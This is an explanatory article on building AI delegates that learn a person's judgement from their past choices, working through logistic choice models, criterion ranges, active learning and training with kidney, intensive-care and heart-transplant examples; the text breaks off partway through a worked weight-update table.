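# Building AI delegates from people's choices, and what they show about modelling human judgement

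## What an AI delegate trained on choices is

An AI delegate is a model that makes choices in place of a particular person, called its principal. In law and economics, a principal is someone who hands a task to an agent. Developers build some delegates by collecting choices the principal has made and fitting a model to them. The model then answers when a similar choice comes up and the principal is away, or when there are more choices than one person could make. The fitted model is also a hypothesis about how the principal judges, so the same techniques interest researchers who only want to understand what influences people's decisions.

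Psychologists fitted statistical models to experts' judgements long before machine learning researchers did, but delegates built for practical use are more recent. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each built a model of how they thought donations should be distributed, and the models then voted on their behalf. Many newer delegates run on large language models. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a public platform where such agents deliberate for absent users. A model fitted to choices between a few described options is much simpler and can be written out on a page.

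### Rules, descriptions and past choices

A principal can tell a delegate what to do by writing rules, by describing preferences in words, or by supplying past choices.

Rules require the least inference. The food-rescue participants could write theirs by assigning points to each feature of a charity, such as its distance from the donor or the poverty rate among its clients. But people who write rules have to know beforehand what they want, including in cases that have not come up yet.

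A description in ordinary language is easier to produce, and language models can act on it. When it fails, it's usually because the person left something out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have refused that ticket but never thought to rule it out.

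When a delegate learns from past choices, the principal doesn't have to explain anything. The principal decides some cases, and the model searches for a pattern that would account for the decisions. But a limited number of choices rarely identifies a preference exactly, because many patterns fit the same choices. A description of the preference can, at least in principle, be as exact as its author wants. Ellis and Huang conclude that theory alone cannot settle whether choices or descriptions serve a principal better.

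The way people instruct a delegate can also change what they ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so that lying was profitable. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share choosing honesty fell to about 75% when they had to write out what a machine should report for each face of the die, about 50% when they picked a dataset to train it on, and about 15% when they only turned a dial between accuracy and profit. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to request cheating when they don't have to spell it out. Picking a ready-made dataset is quite different from handing over one's own record, but the experiment still shows that training data can carry an instruction the person delegating never put into words.

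A revealed preference is inferred from what a person chose, while a stated preference is one the person reports in words, ratings or weights. Economists often draw this line differently, which causes confusion. Fiebig and Yoo, in *Econometrics of Stated Preferences*, reserve "revealed" for choices in actual markets and count answers to hypothetical survey questions as stated preference data, even when the answer is a choice. Ellis and Huang classify preferences by the form of the information, treating choices as revealed and written instructions as stated. Their usage is more practical for delegates, because a model needs quite different methods to learn from choices than from self-descriptions. The economists' distinction between real and hypothetical choices still matters, though, because a survey about fictional patients doesn't determine who gets a kidney.

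### Two patients and one kidney

Researchers have studied these delegates most closely in such surveys. When a donor kidney becomes available, it often suits several patients. The one who receives it typically gains decades of life, while the others keep waiting, may get sicker, and may die before another kidney comes. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only kidney. Participants saw the two patients side by side, each described by a few facts.

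A question of that form is a pairwise comparison, and the facts describing the patients are the criteria. In one of the two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, the criteria were life-years gained from the transplant, number of elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours afterwards, and obesity. The other experiment included child dependents, alcohol consumption and past serious crimes. Some of these criteria would make a doctor uneasy, but they were used because members of the public treat non-medical facts such as dependents and criminal records as morally relevant, according to earlier surveys cited in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025).

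Real kidney allocation works differently. In the United States, patients gain priority based on waiting time, tissue matching, how hard it is to find them a compatible donor, and whether they joined the list as children, according to *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) from HRSA, the federal health agency responsible for the transplant system. A patient's expected survival also counts for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. The guide does not list dependents as a factor. The American system does use a numerical score for survival, with fixed weights on age, years of dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants, but statisticians derived those weights from records of how long patients lived, whereas a delegate's weights come from somebody's choices about who should live longer.

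This example uses two invented patients. Patient A would gain 15 years of life, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. Patient B would gain 8 years, has 2 dependents and has waited 5 years. The example also assumes that a model fitted to one principal's earlier choices produced the weights below.

| Criterion | Patient A | Patient B | Weight per unit | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 15 | 8 | 0.10 | +0.7 |
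| Dependents | 0 | 2 | 0.60 | −1.2 |
| Years waiting | 3 | 5 | 0.20 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | −0.9 |

### From two scores to a probability

A choice model gives each option a single number, called its score, before comparing it with another option. In the simplest models, the score is a weighted sum. Patient A scores 0.10 × 15 + 0.60 × 0 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.1, and patient B scores 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 3.0, so B is ahead by 0.9.

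People do not always pick the option with the higher score, so the model turns the gap into a probability. The usual formula is the logistic choice model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. With a score difference of −0.9, P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.9)), which is about 0.29. The model therefore predicts that this principal will choose B about 71 times in 100 from pairs like this one. Equal scores would give exactly 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, P(A) is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, P(A) is 0.88. Larger leads bring the probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

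Statisticians call this rule the Bradley–Terry model. With weighted-sum scores, it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the options. As Fiebig and Yoo explain, economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person values each option at its weighted sum plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the higher value. The logistic formula follows if the disturbances have a particular distribution. The disturbance represents whatever the analyst cannot observe, such as a criterion missing from the survey or the person's wavering, and the formula does not distinguish between these.

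The ratios between the weights show how the person trades one criterion against another. With weights of 0.60 for a dependent and 0.10 for a life-year, one dependent counts as much as six life-years, and a year of waiting counts as much as two life-years. Patient A would have to gain 24 life-years instead of 15 to score the same as B. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently the person acts on these trade-offs. Doubling all three weights leaves every trade-off the same but lowers P(A) from 0.29 to 0.14. A large weight can therefore come from a person who cares a great deal about that criterion, or from one who is very consistent in all their choices.

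This assumes that each patient has one score, whichever patient they are compared with. A principal who leans towards B over A, and towards C over B, must then lean towards C over A. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) show that the model must apply an S-shaped curve to a difference of scores if three conditions hold: the order of presentation makes no difference, the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C, and the range of probabilities meets a technical condition. The logistic curve is one of several such curves, and these conditions don't require the score to be a weighted sum.

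### What a neural network adds

A weighted sum gives every unit of a criterion the same weight. If the first dependent adds 0.60 to a patient's score, so does each additional one. But Cousins and colleagues mention interview participants who considered only whether a patient had any dependents and ignored how many. No single weight can capture this, because the first dependent should raise the score and further dependents should not change it.

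A neural network can replace the weighted sum and keep the logistic step. It takes the same criteria as inputs, passes weighted sums of them through simple bent functions, and adds up the results to give one score per patient. A common bent function is max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. Two of these functions are enough for the "any dependents" rule. If D is the number of dependents, max(0, D) − max(0, D − 1) is 0 when D is 0 and 1 when D is 1, 2 or 3. Multiplying this by 0.60 gives a patient a fixed bonus for having any dependents. For the two patients above, the score difference becomes 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.3, and P(A) rises from 0.29 to 0.43.

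An analyst who suspected a threshold could build it into a model by hand. The American survival score has one, since age adds to it only beyond 25. A network learns such thresholds from the data, even if no one suspected them. It can also learn interactions, where the importance of one criterion depends on another, as when someone gives less weight to life-years if a patient has children to look after.

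A more flexible model has more numbers to learn. The weighted sum in the example has three. A small network with three inputs and one layer of sixteen bent units has eighty that affect the choice, and the principal's record has to determine them all. The network's numbers are also hard to read. Cousins and colleagues point out that a network may well learn a threshold but will not show it as a step in the decision.

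In either case, training adjusts the model's numbers little by little so that it gives higher probability to the choices the principal made. Each item in the record consists of descriptions of two patients and the principal's choice between them. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training choices almost perfectly, including their quirks and slips, and still predict poorly on a new pair of patients. Developers therefore keep some choices, called held-out data, out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these choices that the model predicts correctly.

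Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant, trained it on 70% of that person's choices and tested it on the other 30%, repeating the procedure twenty times. Boerstler and colleagues asked for 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions, so a participant who answered all of them would supply 420 choices for training and 180 for testing. The test choices can also be collected afterwards. Ellis and Huang did this by giving people a fresh set of problems once the delegates had their instructions. Either way, the score depends only on whether the predicted choice matches the principal's, not on the probability the model assigned to it. For patients A and B, the weighted-sum model predicts B because P(A) is below one half. If the principal chose B, the prediction counts as correct, and it would count equally if P(A) were 0.49.

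### Prediction, reasoning and standing

People who build a delegate, or trust one, may be claiming rather different things for it.

The most modest claim is that the delegate predicts the principal's choices. Given a new pair of patients like those in the record, it picks the one the principal would have picked. Held-out accuracy tests this claim directly, and for some purposes accurate prediction is enough. For example, a shopping assistant can reliably order the right coffee without sharing its owner's reasons.

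A stronger claim is that the delegate reproduces the principal's reasoning, a property called process fidelity. Suppose the principal counts the criteria on which each patient is ahead and ignores the size of the differences. Patient A is ahead on life-years and B on dependents and waiting time, so the principal chooses B by two to one. The weighted sum, which takes account of size, also favours B. But suppose instead that A would gain 25 years and B 5, A has no dependents and B has one, and A has waited 3 years and B 4. Counting still favours B by two to one, but the weighted sum now favours A by 1.2, and the model's predicted probability of choosing A is 0.77. A test made up only of pairs like the first would not reveal that the two procedures differ.

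The most ambitious claim is that the delegate has the standing to replace the person's judgement, so that its answer may settle who gets the kidney. Accuracy and shared reasoning are not enough to give it that standing. Somebody who has worked beside a surgeon for twenty years may predict her decisions, and even give her reasons for them, without having any right to make them for her. Standing depends partly on whether the person's quick choices between fictional patients express what they would endorse after reflection. It also depends on whether they agreed to let the delegate decide and can overrule it, and on whether a person may hand over this kind of decision at all.

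## Choosing the criteria, the questions and the weights

A choice model can only estimate weights for facts that appear in the questions. If both patients in every pair had waited equally long, the delegate could not learn the principal's views on waiting, however strong they were. Much of a delegate's accuracy therefore depends on what its designers decide before the principal answers any questions.

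### Which criteria to show

Choosing the criteria can take longer than collecting the choices. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows intensive-care doctors how their colleagues would probably decide whether to continue or withdraw life support. The method, BAIT, comes from Councyl, a Delft company that four of the authors own, co-founded or work for. Between May 2022 and August 2023, doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals met with specialists in choice experiments to work out which facts matter. They tried an early version on 23 doctors, who read a short narrative about each invented patient. After hearing their comments, the team replaced the narratives with forms that list the criteria, reworded some criteria, and removed medically implausible combinations.

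The final form had twelve criteria, including age, frailty, suffering, probable lasting damage to the heart, lungs and other organs, and whether the patient or family would accept physical disability. It left out bed shortages, staffing, religion and earlier talks with the family, although Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that these all affect real decisions. It also didn't name a disease for the patients.

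People fill such gaps with their own assumptions. Someone who reads that patient A would gain 15 years from a kidney and patient B only 8 may assume that A is younger. The weight on life-years then includes how that person feels about age. Showing age separately would fix this, but every extra criterion gives people more to read and the model more to learn. Some criteria also turn out not to matter. The Amsterdam doctors included the expected length of further intensive care in their list, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions.

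There is also the question of whether to describe patients at all. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends. In their view, people should say what they want a transplant system to achieve, and a computer should work out which allocation rule achieves it. Their participants compared two versions of the American heart-transplant system on six yearly results:

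- life-years gained per donor heart
- survival on the waiting list
- the share of waiting patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from poor communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels

This is a sensible way to set policy for a whole country, but it suits a personal delegate less well. A delegate can't use preferences over yearly results to decide which of two patients should get today's kidney without a simulator that connects single decisions to those results. Some people also care about the means, not just the results. A principal who thinks a parent of young children has a stronger claim is making a judgement about that patient, which can't be expressed as a preference over the six results.

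### How far each criterion ranges

Designers also have to set the lowest and highest value of each criterion. This range affects what people mean, or seem to mean, when they call one criterion more important than another.

In the kidney example, the weights were 0.10 per life-year, 0.60 per dependent and 0.20 per year of waiting. The weight for dependents is six times the weight for life-years only because one dependent is a big step on its scale and one life-year is a small step on its own. To compare criteria fairly, analysts multiply each weight by the range of its criterion, which gives the largest difference that criterion could make between two patients. Suppose the patients in the survey differ by up to 20 life-years, 3 dependents and 8 years of waiting.

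| Criterion | Weight per unit | Range | Weight × range | Share of total | Share if life-years range over only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 | 37% | 23% |
| Dependents | 0.60 | 3 | 1.8 | 33% | 41% |
| Years waiting | 0.20 | 8 | 1.6 | 30% | 36% |

Life-years now come first. But if the designers had used patients who differed by at most 10 life-years, the same principal with the same weights would appear to care least about life-years. So "37% of the decision" depends on both the person and the survey, and doesn't apply to a survey with other ranges.

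The results of Thoral and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their model, going from a disability the patient would possibly accept to one they would most likely find unacceptable lowers the score for continuing treatment by 3.28. Each step in age lowers it by 1.85, but age has three steps (40 to 55, 55 to 70 and 70 to 85), so it can lower the score by 5.55 in total. This is why Thoral and colleagues list age as the most important criterion. If all the patients had been 55 or 70, the patient's own wishes would have ranked first.

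The range should cover the cases the delegate will face, because the answers provide no evidence about cases outside it. But if the range is so wide that one patient would gain 40 years of life and the other 1, almost everyone gives the same answer, and the designers learn little about how a particular principal weighs dependents.

### Fixed sets of questions

The twelve BAIT criteria have between two and four levels each, which makes 124,416 possible patients before the implausible ones are removed. Each doctor judged 25 patients. A fixed design is a set of questions chosen in advance so that a few answers reveal as much as possible about the weights.

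It matters most that each level appears often enough and that the criteria vary independently. If the patients with more dependents had always waited longer too, a principal who kept choosing them might care about either fact, and no number of answers to those questions would show which. Such overlaps are common in real records, which is one reason to use invented patients. It also helps to avoid pairs in which one patient is ahead on every criterion, because they show whether the principal is paying attention but not how they make trade-offs.

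An efficient design uses a rough guess at the weights, which can come from a pilot, to find the questions whose answers would narrow the weights down most. Thoral and colleagues generated their questions with design software that balanced the levels and kept the correlations between criteria low.

Of the 75 doctors invited to the final experiment, 36 completed it, making 900 decisions in total. The doctors saw one patient at a time, rather than comparing pairs, and chose to continue treatment, continue for a trial week, or withdraw. The model gives each option a score, with withdrawal fixed at 0. To get an option's probability, it takes the exponential of that option's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all three scores. With two options, this is the logistic formula from the kidney example.

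One example is a 70-year-old of middling frailty whose life expectancy before admission was more than five years. The patient isn't improving but suffers little, and doctors expect mild heart trouble and moderate lung damage. If the patient might accept disability, the published weights give a score of about 2.5 for continuing and 1.6 for the trial week. These scores imply that 67% of doctors would continue, 27% would choose the trial and 5% would withdraw. If the patient would most likely find disability unacceptable, the figures become 22%, 33% and 45%.

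The fit is moderate. The model gives the decision a doctor made a probability of 0.45 on (geometric) average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing, even when tested on the same decisions used to estimate the weights. A larger limitation for anyone who wants a personal delegate is that the model describes the group. It contains 26 numbers, and each doctor made only 25 decisions, which is too few to fit a separate model for each doctor. Another worry is that a tool that reports the majority view could make practice more conservative.

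Differences between subgroups are hard to interpret for a related reason. The ten trainee specialists had larger weights than the senior doctors on almost every criterion, though only the difference on frailty remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The trainees may have chosen more consistently rather than held stronger views, or 250 decisions may have been too few to estimate 26 numbers reliably.

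### Letting the answers choose the next question

A fixed design wastes questions on people whose answers are already predictable. Active learning avoids this by updating the model after each answer and using it to pick the next question. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version, uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. If each question is a choice between two patients, the next question uses the pair for which the predicted probability of choosing the first patient is closest to 0.5.

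Suppose a designer wants to know how many life-years one dependent is worth to a principal, and believes the answer lies between 0 and 20. The designer first asks the principal to choose between two otherwise identical patients, one who would gain 10 more years of life and one who has one more dependent. If the principal chooses the patient who would gain more years, a dependent is worth less than 10. The next question uses 5 years, and if the principal now chooses the patient with the extra dependent, the value lies between 5 and 10. A third question at 7.5 years halves the interval again. With several criteria, each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the best question is one that divides the remaining space near the middle.

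Zilberstein and colleagues built their heart-transplant study on this idea. For up to 30 questions, their program cuts the space of possible weights near its centre. If the result isn't precise enough, the program switches to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to finish. This procedure compares small samples of candidate answers and eliminates every candidate the results rule out. In simulations with six criteria, the cutting method alone needed about 50 questions to reach the target precision, and the combined method needed fewer. Random questions failed to reach it within 250.

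The 26 real participants, recruited from academic communities, needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Each question was a comparison of two columns of statistics. The study dropped people who gave up, which they did after about 8 questions, so the weights come only from those with the patience to finish.

The program then tested the fitted weights on 10 random questions per person. They predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% after leaving out the cases that participants said were too close to call. Accuracy was 93.6% when wrong predictions didn't count as errors if the two scores were within 0.1 of each other, a measure that counts only serious mistakes. Half of the participants had explained some of their answers. On this group, language models that read the answers and explanations reached at most 79.2%, while the weighted sum reached 82.3%.

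With every criterion scaled from 0 to 1, life-years gained had the highest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28. Travel distance had the lowest, 0.04. But people differed a lot, and the weight on hard-to-match patients, for example, averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16.

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise a score based on the average of everyone's weights, and simulated it on real patient data from 2019. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing American rules. A simple policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most life-years reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the elicited weights.

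### Why active learning can fail for moral choices

In those simulations, the simulated people made their choices using a weighted sum, which was the kind of rule the program was looking for. Real people's moral judgements may not work this way. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues point out that active learning depends on preferences that stay stable during the questioning, a model of the right general form, and answers without much noise. When they simulated people who violated these assumptions, active learning sometimes did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

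The kidney example shows how serious noise can be. Its weights make one dependent worth six life-years, so the search above should end with the interval from 5 to 7.5. But this principal answers inconsistently. At 10 years against one dependent, the scores differ by only 0.4, and the logistic formula gives a 60% chance of the expected answer. The chance is 52% at 5 years and 54% at 7.5 years. All three answers come out as expected only about 17% of the time, and in every other case the search permanently discards the true value.

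Better methods lower a value's probability instead of ruling it out, or allow a margin of error, as Zilberstein and colleagues do. With noisy simulated answers, their combined method made 30% less error than a search that worked through the criteria by halving. A method that asks about the most uncertain cases will still ask many questions about cases where the principal is torn. Another question helps if the model is uncertain about a pair because it lacks data, but if the uncertainty comes from the person wavering, another answer is close to a coin toss.

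If a learner's model has the wrong shape, the questions it chooses may never reveal the error. Suppose a principal cares only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A learner that assumes every dependent adds the same weight will keep choosing questions to measure that weight more precisely, and may never ask the ones that would show that only the first dependent matters. Random questions are less efficient but don't rely on this assumption. The order of questions can matter too, because a principal may answer the same question differently after ten agonising choices in a row than among easy ones.

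Even where none of these problems arises, the gain can be small. Liscio and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling, random selection and a strategy of their own for training a language model to recognise values in short texts. The model improved at about the same rate with all three. For moral choices, it seems safest to combine some questions chosen by the learner with a good number drawn at random, and to keep some of the random ones for testing. A test made up only of questions the learner chose would contain far more close calls than the delegate will meet in use.

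### How many questions, and which answers to allow

The number of answers needed to fit a model depends on how many numbers have to be estimated and how precisely. Six weights contain five free numbers, since only their ratios affect the trade-offs. Halving the error in each of the five makes the region of possible weights 32 times smaller, which takes at least five more yes-or-no answers even if every question is perfect. A weighted sum can therefore be made more precise with fairly few extra answers. But Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if preferences are assumed only to follow the rule that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

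People's patience also limits how many questions they can be asked. The BAIT doctors answered 25 questions and the heart-transplant participants about 40, while Boerstler and colleagues spread up to 600 kidney comparisons over ten sessions. People eventually get tired, and then it's better to stop or continue another day than to collect more answers.

Designers also have to decide whether people may decline to choose. The heart-transplant survey had a button for "too close to call", and the program treated it as evidence that the two scores were nearly equal. A tie can be very informative, since it fixes a trade-off almost exactly. But people may also press such a button because they find the two patients' claims impossible to compare, or because they object to choosing at all. A follow-up question in which one patient would gain an extra year of life can help to tell these reasons apart.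 If the patients were really tied, the extra year should decide the choice. Someone who still can't choose probably doesn't think of the two claims as amounts on one scale, and a model with a single score per patient will misdescribe that person.

When people are forced to choose, a tie and an impossible dilemma look the same in the data, because both produce answers that go either way. But if declining is allowed, some people will use it to avoid the hardest questions, which reveal the most about trade-offs. The survey could let people decline and ask for a reason when they do.

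Some questions should appear twice to measure how often people change their answers, because no delegate should be expected to match a person more closely than the person matches themselves. The repeats should be drawn at random from the same pool as the test questions, since repeating only lopsided pairs would make people look too consistent and repeating only close calls would make them look too erratic. Leaving a long gap and swapping the patients' positions on the screen makes it harder for people to answer by remembering which side they chose.

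### Asking people for their weights

A designer could skip these comparisons and ask people how much each criterion counts. The weights people give are called stated weights, and those a model derives from their choices are called inferred weights. Stated weights are used in practice, for example in the score that ranks patients for lung transplants in the United States. The score adds up weighted patient attributes, and Zilberstein and colleagues describe how its designers drew on the analytic hierarchy process, in which stakeholders compare the attributes directly.

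A question like "How important is waiting time?" doesn't specify a range, so one person may be thinking of a few months and another of eight years. It is better to describe a patient with the worst value on every criterion, then ask people which criterion they would improve first, from its worst value to its best, and how much the other improvements would be worth relative to that one. This gives numbers that can be compared with the table above.

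Even when the question is clear, people may not know how much weight they give each criterion. In a 1971 review of the early research, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate how much they use minor facts and underestimate how heavily they depend on a few major ones. For example, a person may say that five criteria matter about equally, while two of them account for nearly all of that person's choices. Later work suggested that people have somewhat more insight than this. In studies by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty around 1990, many participants had trouble stating their weights unaided but could recognise the weights inferred from their own judgements when shown them among other people's.

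In the Amsterdam study, Thoral and colleagues, several of them intensive-care doctors who helped to choose the criteria, expected frailty to have a large effect once the form included it, but age still had a greater effect in the model. They suggest that people struggle to explain difficult ethical decisions partly because they make them intuitively, and they see it as an advantage that their method doesn't require anyone to explain these decisions. They also admit that the weights don't show why a criterion mattered to the doctors.

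It is much easier for people to report a general tendency, such as being cautious, than to say how many life-years a dependent is worth. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes research in which people simply said how willing they were to take risks. Their answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of their attitude to risk and predicted how they behaved in experiments with real money.

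### A written prompt or a record of choices

A principal can write instructions instead of giving numbers. Ellis and Huang compared instructions with choices in a study of 267 Americans who picked between lotteries. Each person first chose from 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for known departures from standard economic theory. Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how they like to choose. They could see their earlier answers and had at least a minute to write. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received the 13 choices, and another received the prompt. Both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The agents' decisions could determine the participants' bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

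The agent given the choices matched 74% of the new decisions, and the agent given the prompt matched 71%, a small but statistically solid difference. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%, because most people like more money and dislike some kinds of risk. So the prompt added six points and the choices added nine. A conventional economic model fitted to the same 13 choices reached 75%, so the language model had no special advantage in predicting from them.

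The agent did about as well with two answers from the hard pairs, or two from the pairs that tested economic theory, as it did with written instructions. Two answers from the easy pairs only brought it to 68%. This is to be expected, since nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer does little to distinguish one person from another.

The prompts did worse even though a written description can carry the information in a person's choices. Ellis and Huang had the language model write its own description of each person from the 13 choices. An agent given this description matched 73% of the new decisions, which was not statistically different from the result for the agent given the choices themselves. People had difficulty writing such a description. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while the model's descriptions averaged 1,546.

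The gap was widest for people whose choices are hardest to summarise. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. Under standard theory, they should still prefer the smaller prize when both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, but many people switch to the larger one. People could show up to four inconsistencies of this kind in the first round. Each was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 for the agent with the choices. People who showed none did about equally well with either agent.

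On average, then, choices have an edge, but not for everyone. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts for 28%, and the rest tied. People couldn't tell which method worked better for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it when asked which of the two should act for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most chose the agent they believed to be better, but their beliefs were often wrong. A designer who lets principals choose how to instruct their delegate should therefore show them some test results first.

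The language model also affected which source the agent followed when the prompt and the choices conflicted. An agent given both followed the prompt in 67% of conflicts when it ran on Claude and in 49% when it ran on GPT-5.4. A principal who supplies both may therefore get a different delegate depending on which company's model it runs on.

Lotteries are not moral choices, and it isn't obvious which way the result would shift for kidneys. In a lottery, people decide about their own money, and everyone can compare the options by their probabilities and prizes. Moral views may be harder to put into numbers, which would favour learning from people's choices. But people also hold moral rules that they can state in a sentence, such as "A criminal record should never count". Inferring from comparisons that a weight is exactly zero would take many of them, and the inference could never be certain.

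### When choices and reasons disagree

A principal's stated reasons may also conflict with their choices. Liscio and colleagues studied this in a Dutch consultation on energy policy, in which 1,376 residents of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six options and 876 of them wrote reasons for at least one of their choices. The researchers wanted to rank five values for each resident, including cost-effectiveness, protecting the landscape and self-determination.

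One method inferred a resident's values from choices alone. It started with a list of the values each option served, based on how often residents mentioned them, then scored each value by adding up the points the resident gave to every option serving it. Another method ignored the points and counted the values mentioned in the resident's reasons. A combined method started from the points but gave priority to the reasons where the two conflicted. For example, if a resident supported an option and mentioned only self-determination, the method could stop counting that option's points towards cost-effectiveness for that resident.

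Two human judges read residents' choices and reasons and ranked pairs of values for them. Where the judges agreed, the method that combined choices and reasons matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combination. This looks like the opposite of what Ellis and Huang found, but several features of the study favoured the reasons. The judges had read the reasons, and the residents never confirmed the judges' rankings. The judges also agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made. The method based on choices was at a serious disadvantage because all six options counted as serving cost-effectiveness, so that value came first for every resident, however they had divided their points.

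The two studies also had different aims. Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent could predict the next choice, and past choices are natural evidence for that. Liscio and colleagues wanted to know what people value, but the same choice can serve several values. One person may support solar panels for the climate and another for the savings, and the two will behave differently once panels become expensive.

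When a principal's choices and stated reasons conflict, the best use a delegate can make of the conflict is to ask another question. Suppose a principal picks patient B and writes that B has waited longer, but in the fitted model, B's two dependents account for most of the choice. The model's weights may be wrong, the principal may be mistaken about their own reasons, or the explanation may be incomplete. Asking about a new pair, in which B still has two dependents but has waited less time than A, would help to decide between these possibilities. Liscio and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale. An AI agent would approach the people whose choices conflict most with their reasons, check whether it has understood them, and let them revise either.

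### Choosing in order to teach

A principal who trains a delegate knows that their answers will shape its behaviour, and may answer differently as a result. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Those who believed they were training an AI insisted more often on a fair share, even when this cost them money, and continued to do so after learning that the training had ended.

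The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), people made 30 decisions about dividing money between themselves and a partner. An algorithm learned from these decisions and then made one more on their behalf. Telling people that the algorithm would also decide for future participants did not change how they chose. Neither did giving them a financial stake in what those participants received. They became clearly less selfish only when they had that stake and an even chance of swapping places with their partner in the future payoff.

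People's choices may still be useful data even if training a delegate changes them. A principal who chooses more fairly than usual may be showing the delegate how to behave, and might be unhappy with one that copied their everyday habits. But a delegate trained on those fairer choices will predict the principal's everyday habits less well. Wouter Kool, who co-authored the ultimatum-game experiments, also cautions that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, so designers can't assume that the fairer answers were the more considered ones.

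A personal delegate's principal has to know how their choices will be used. Designers can, however, make sure that people know the same things about that use when they give the training answers as when they give the test answers. They can also ask some of the questions twice, once as a private choice and once as an instruction to the delegate. Where the two answers differ, the principal can say which one the delegate should follow.

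## Training a neural network to reproduce the choices

Once the principal has answered the questions, a standard algorithm fits a model to the answers. It works the same way for a weighted sum and for a neural network. AI developers use much the same method to build models that predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, as Sun, Shen and Ton describe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). For a principal who has made 600 kidney choices, the steps are:

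1. Turn each patient into a list of numbers. Years and counts stay as they are, a yes-or-no fact becomes 1 or 0, and a fact with several unordered values, such as the cause of the kidney failure, gets a separate 0-or-1 input for each value.
2. Scale the inputs. Subtracting a criterion's lowest value and dividing by its range puts every input between 0 and 1.
3. Split the choices at random, for example into 340 for training, 80 for validation and 180 for testing. If the survey asked a question twice, both answers go into the same group. Otherwise the model could pass the test by remembering.
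4. Give the model small random weights and compute the probability it assigns to each training choice. A formula called the loss turns these probabilities into a measure of how badly the model fits.
5. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and do this again for the next batch of choices.
6. After each full pass through the training choices, compute the loss on the validation choices. Stop when it no longer falls, and keep the weights from the best pass.
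7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 from several other random starting points, compare the results by their validation loss, and only then use the test choices.

### One update, worked by hand

The usual loss is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the principal's actual choice. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so it penalises confident mistakes severely.

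For patients A and B, the weights of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20 gave A a probability of 0.289. Suppose the principal chooses A anyway. The loss is −ln(0.289), or 1.24. Calculus shows which way to move the weights. When the principal chooses A, each weight in a weighted sum changes by

step size × (1 − P(A)) × (A's value − B's value)

The designer sets the step size, here 0.01, and 1 − P(A) is 0.711. This example uses the original units, without scaling.

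| Criterion | A − B | Old weight | Change | New weight | New weight × (A − B) |
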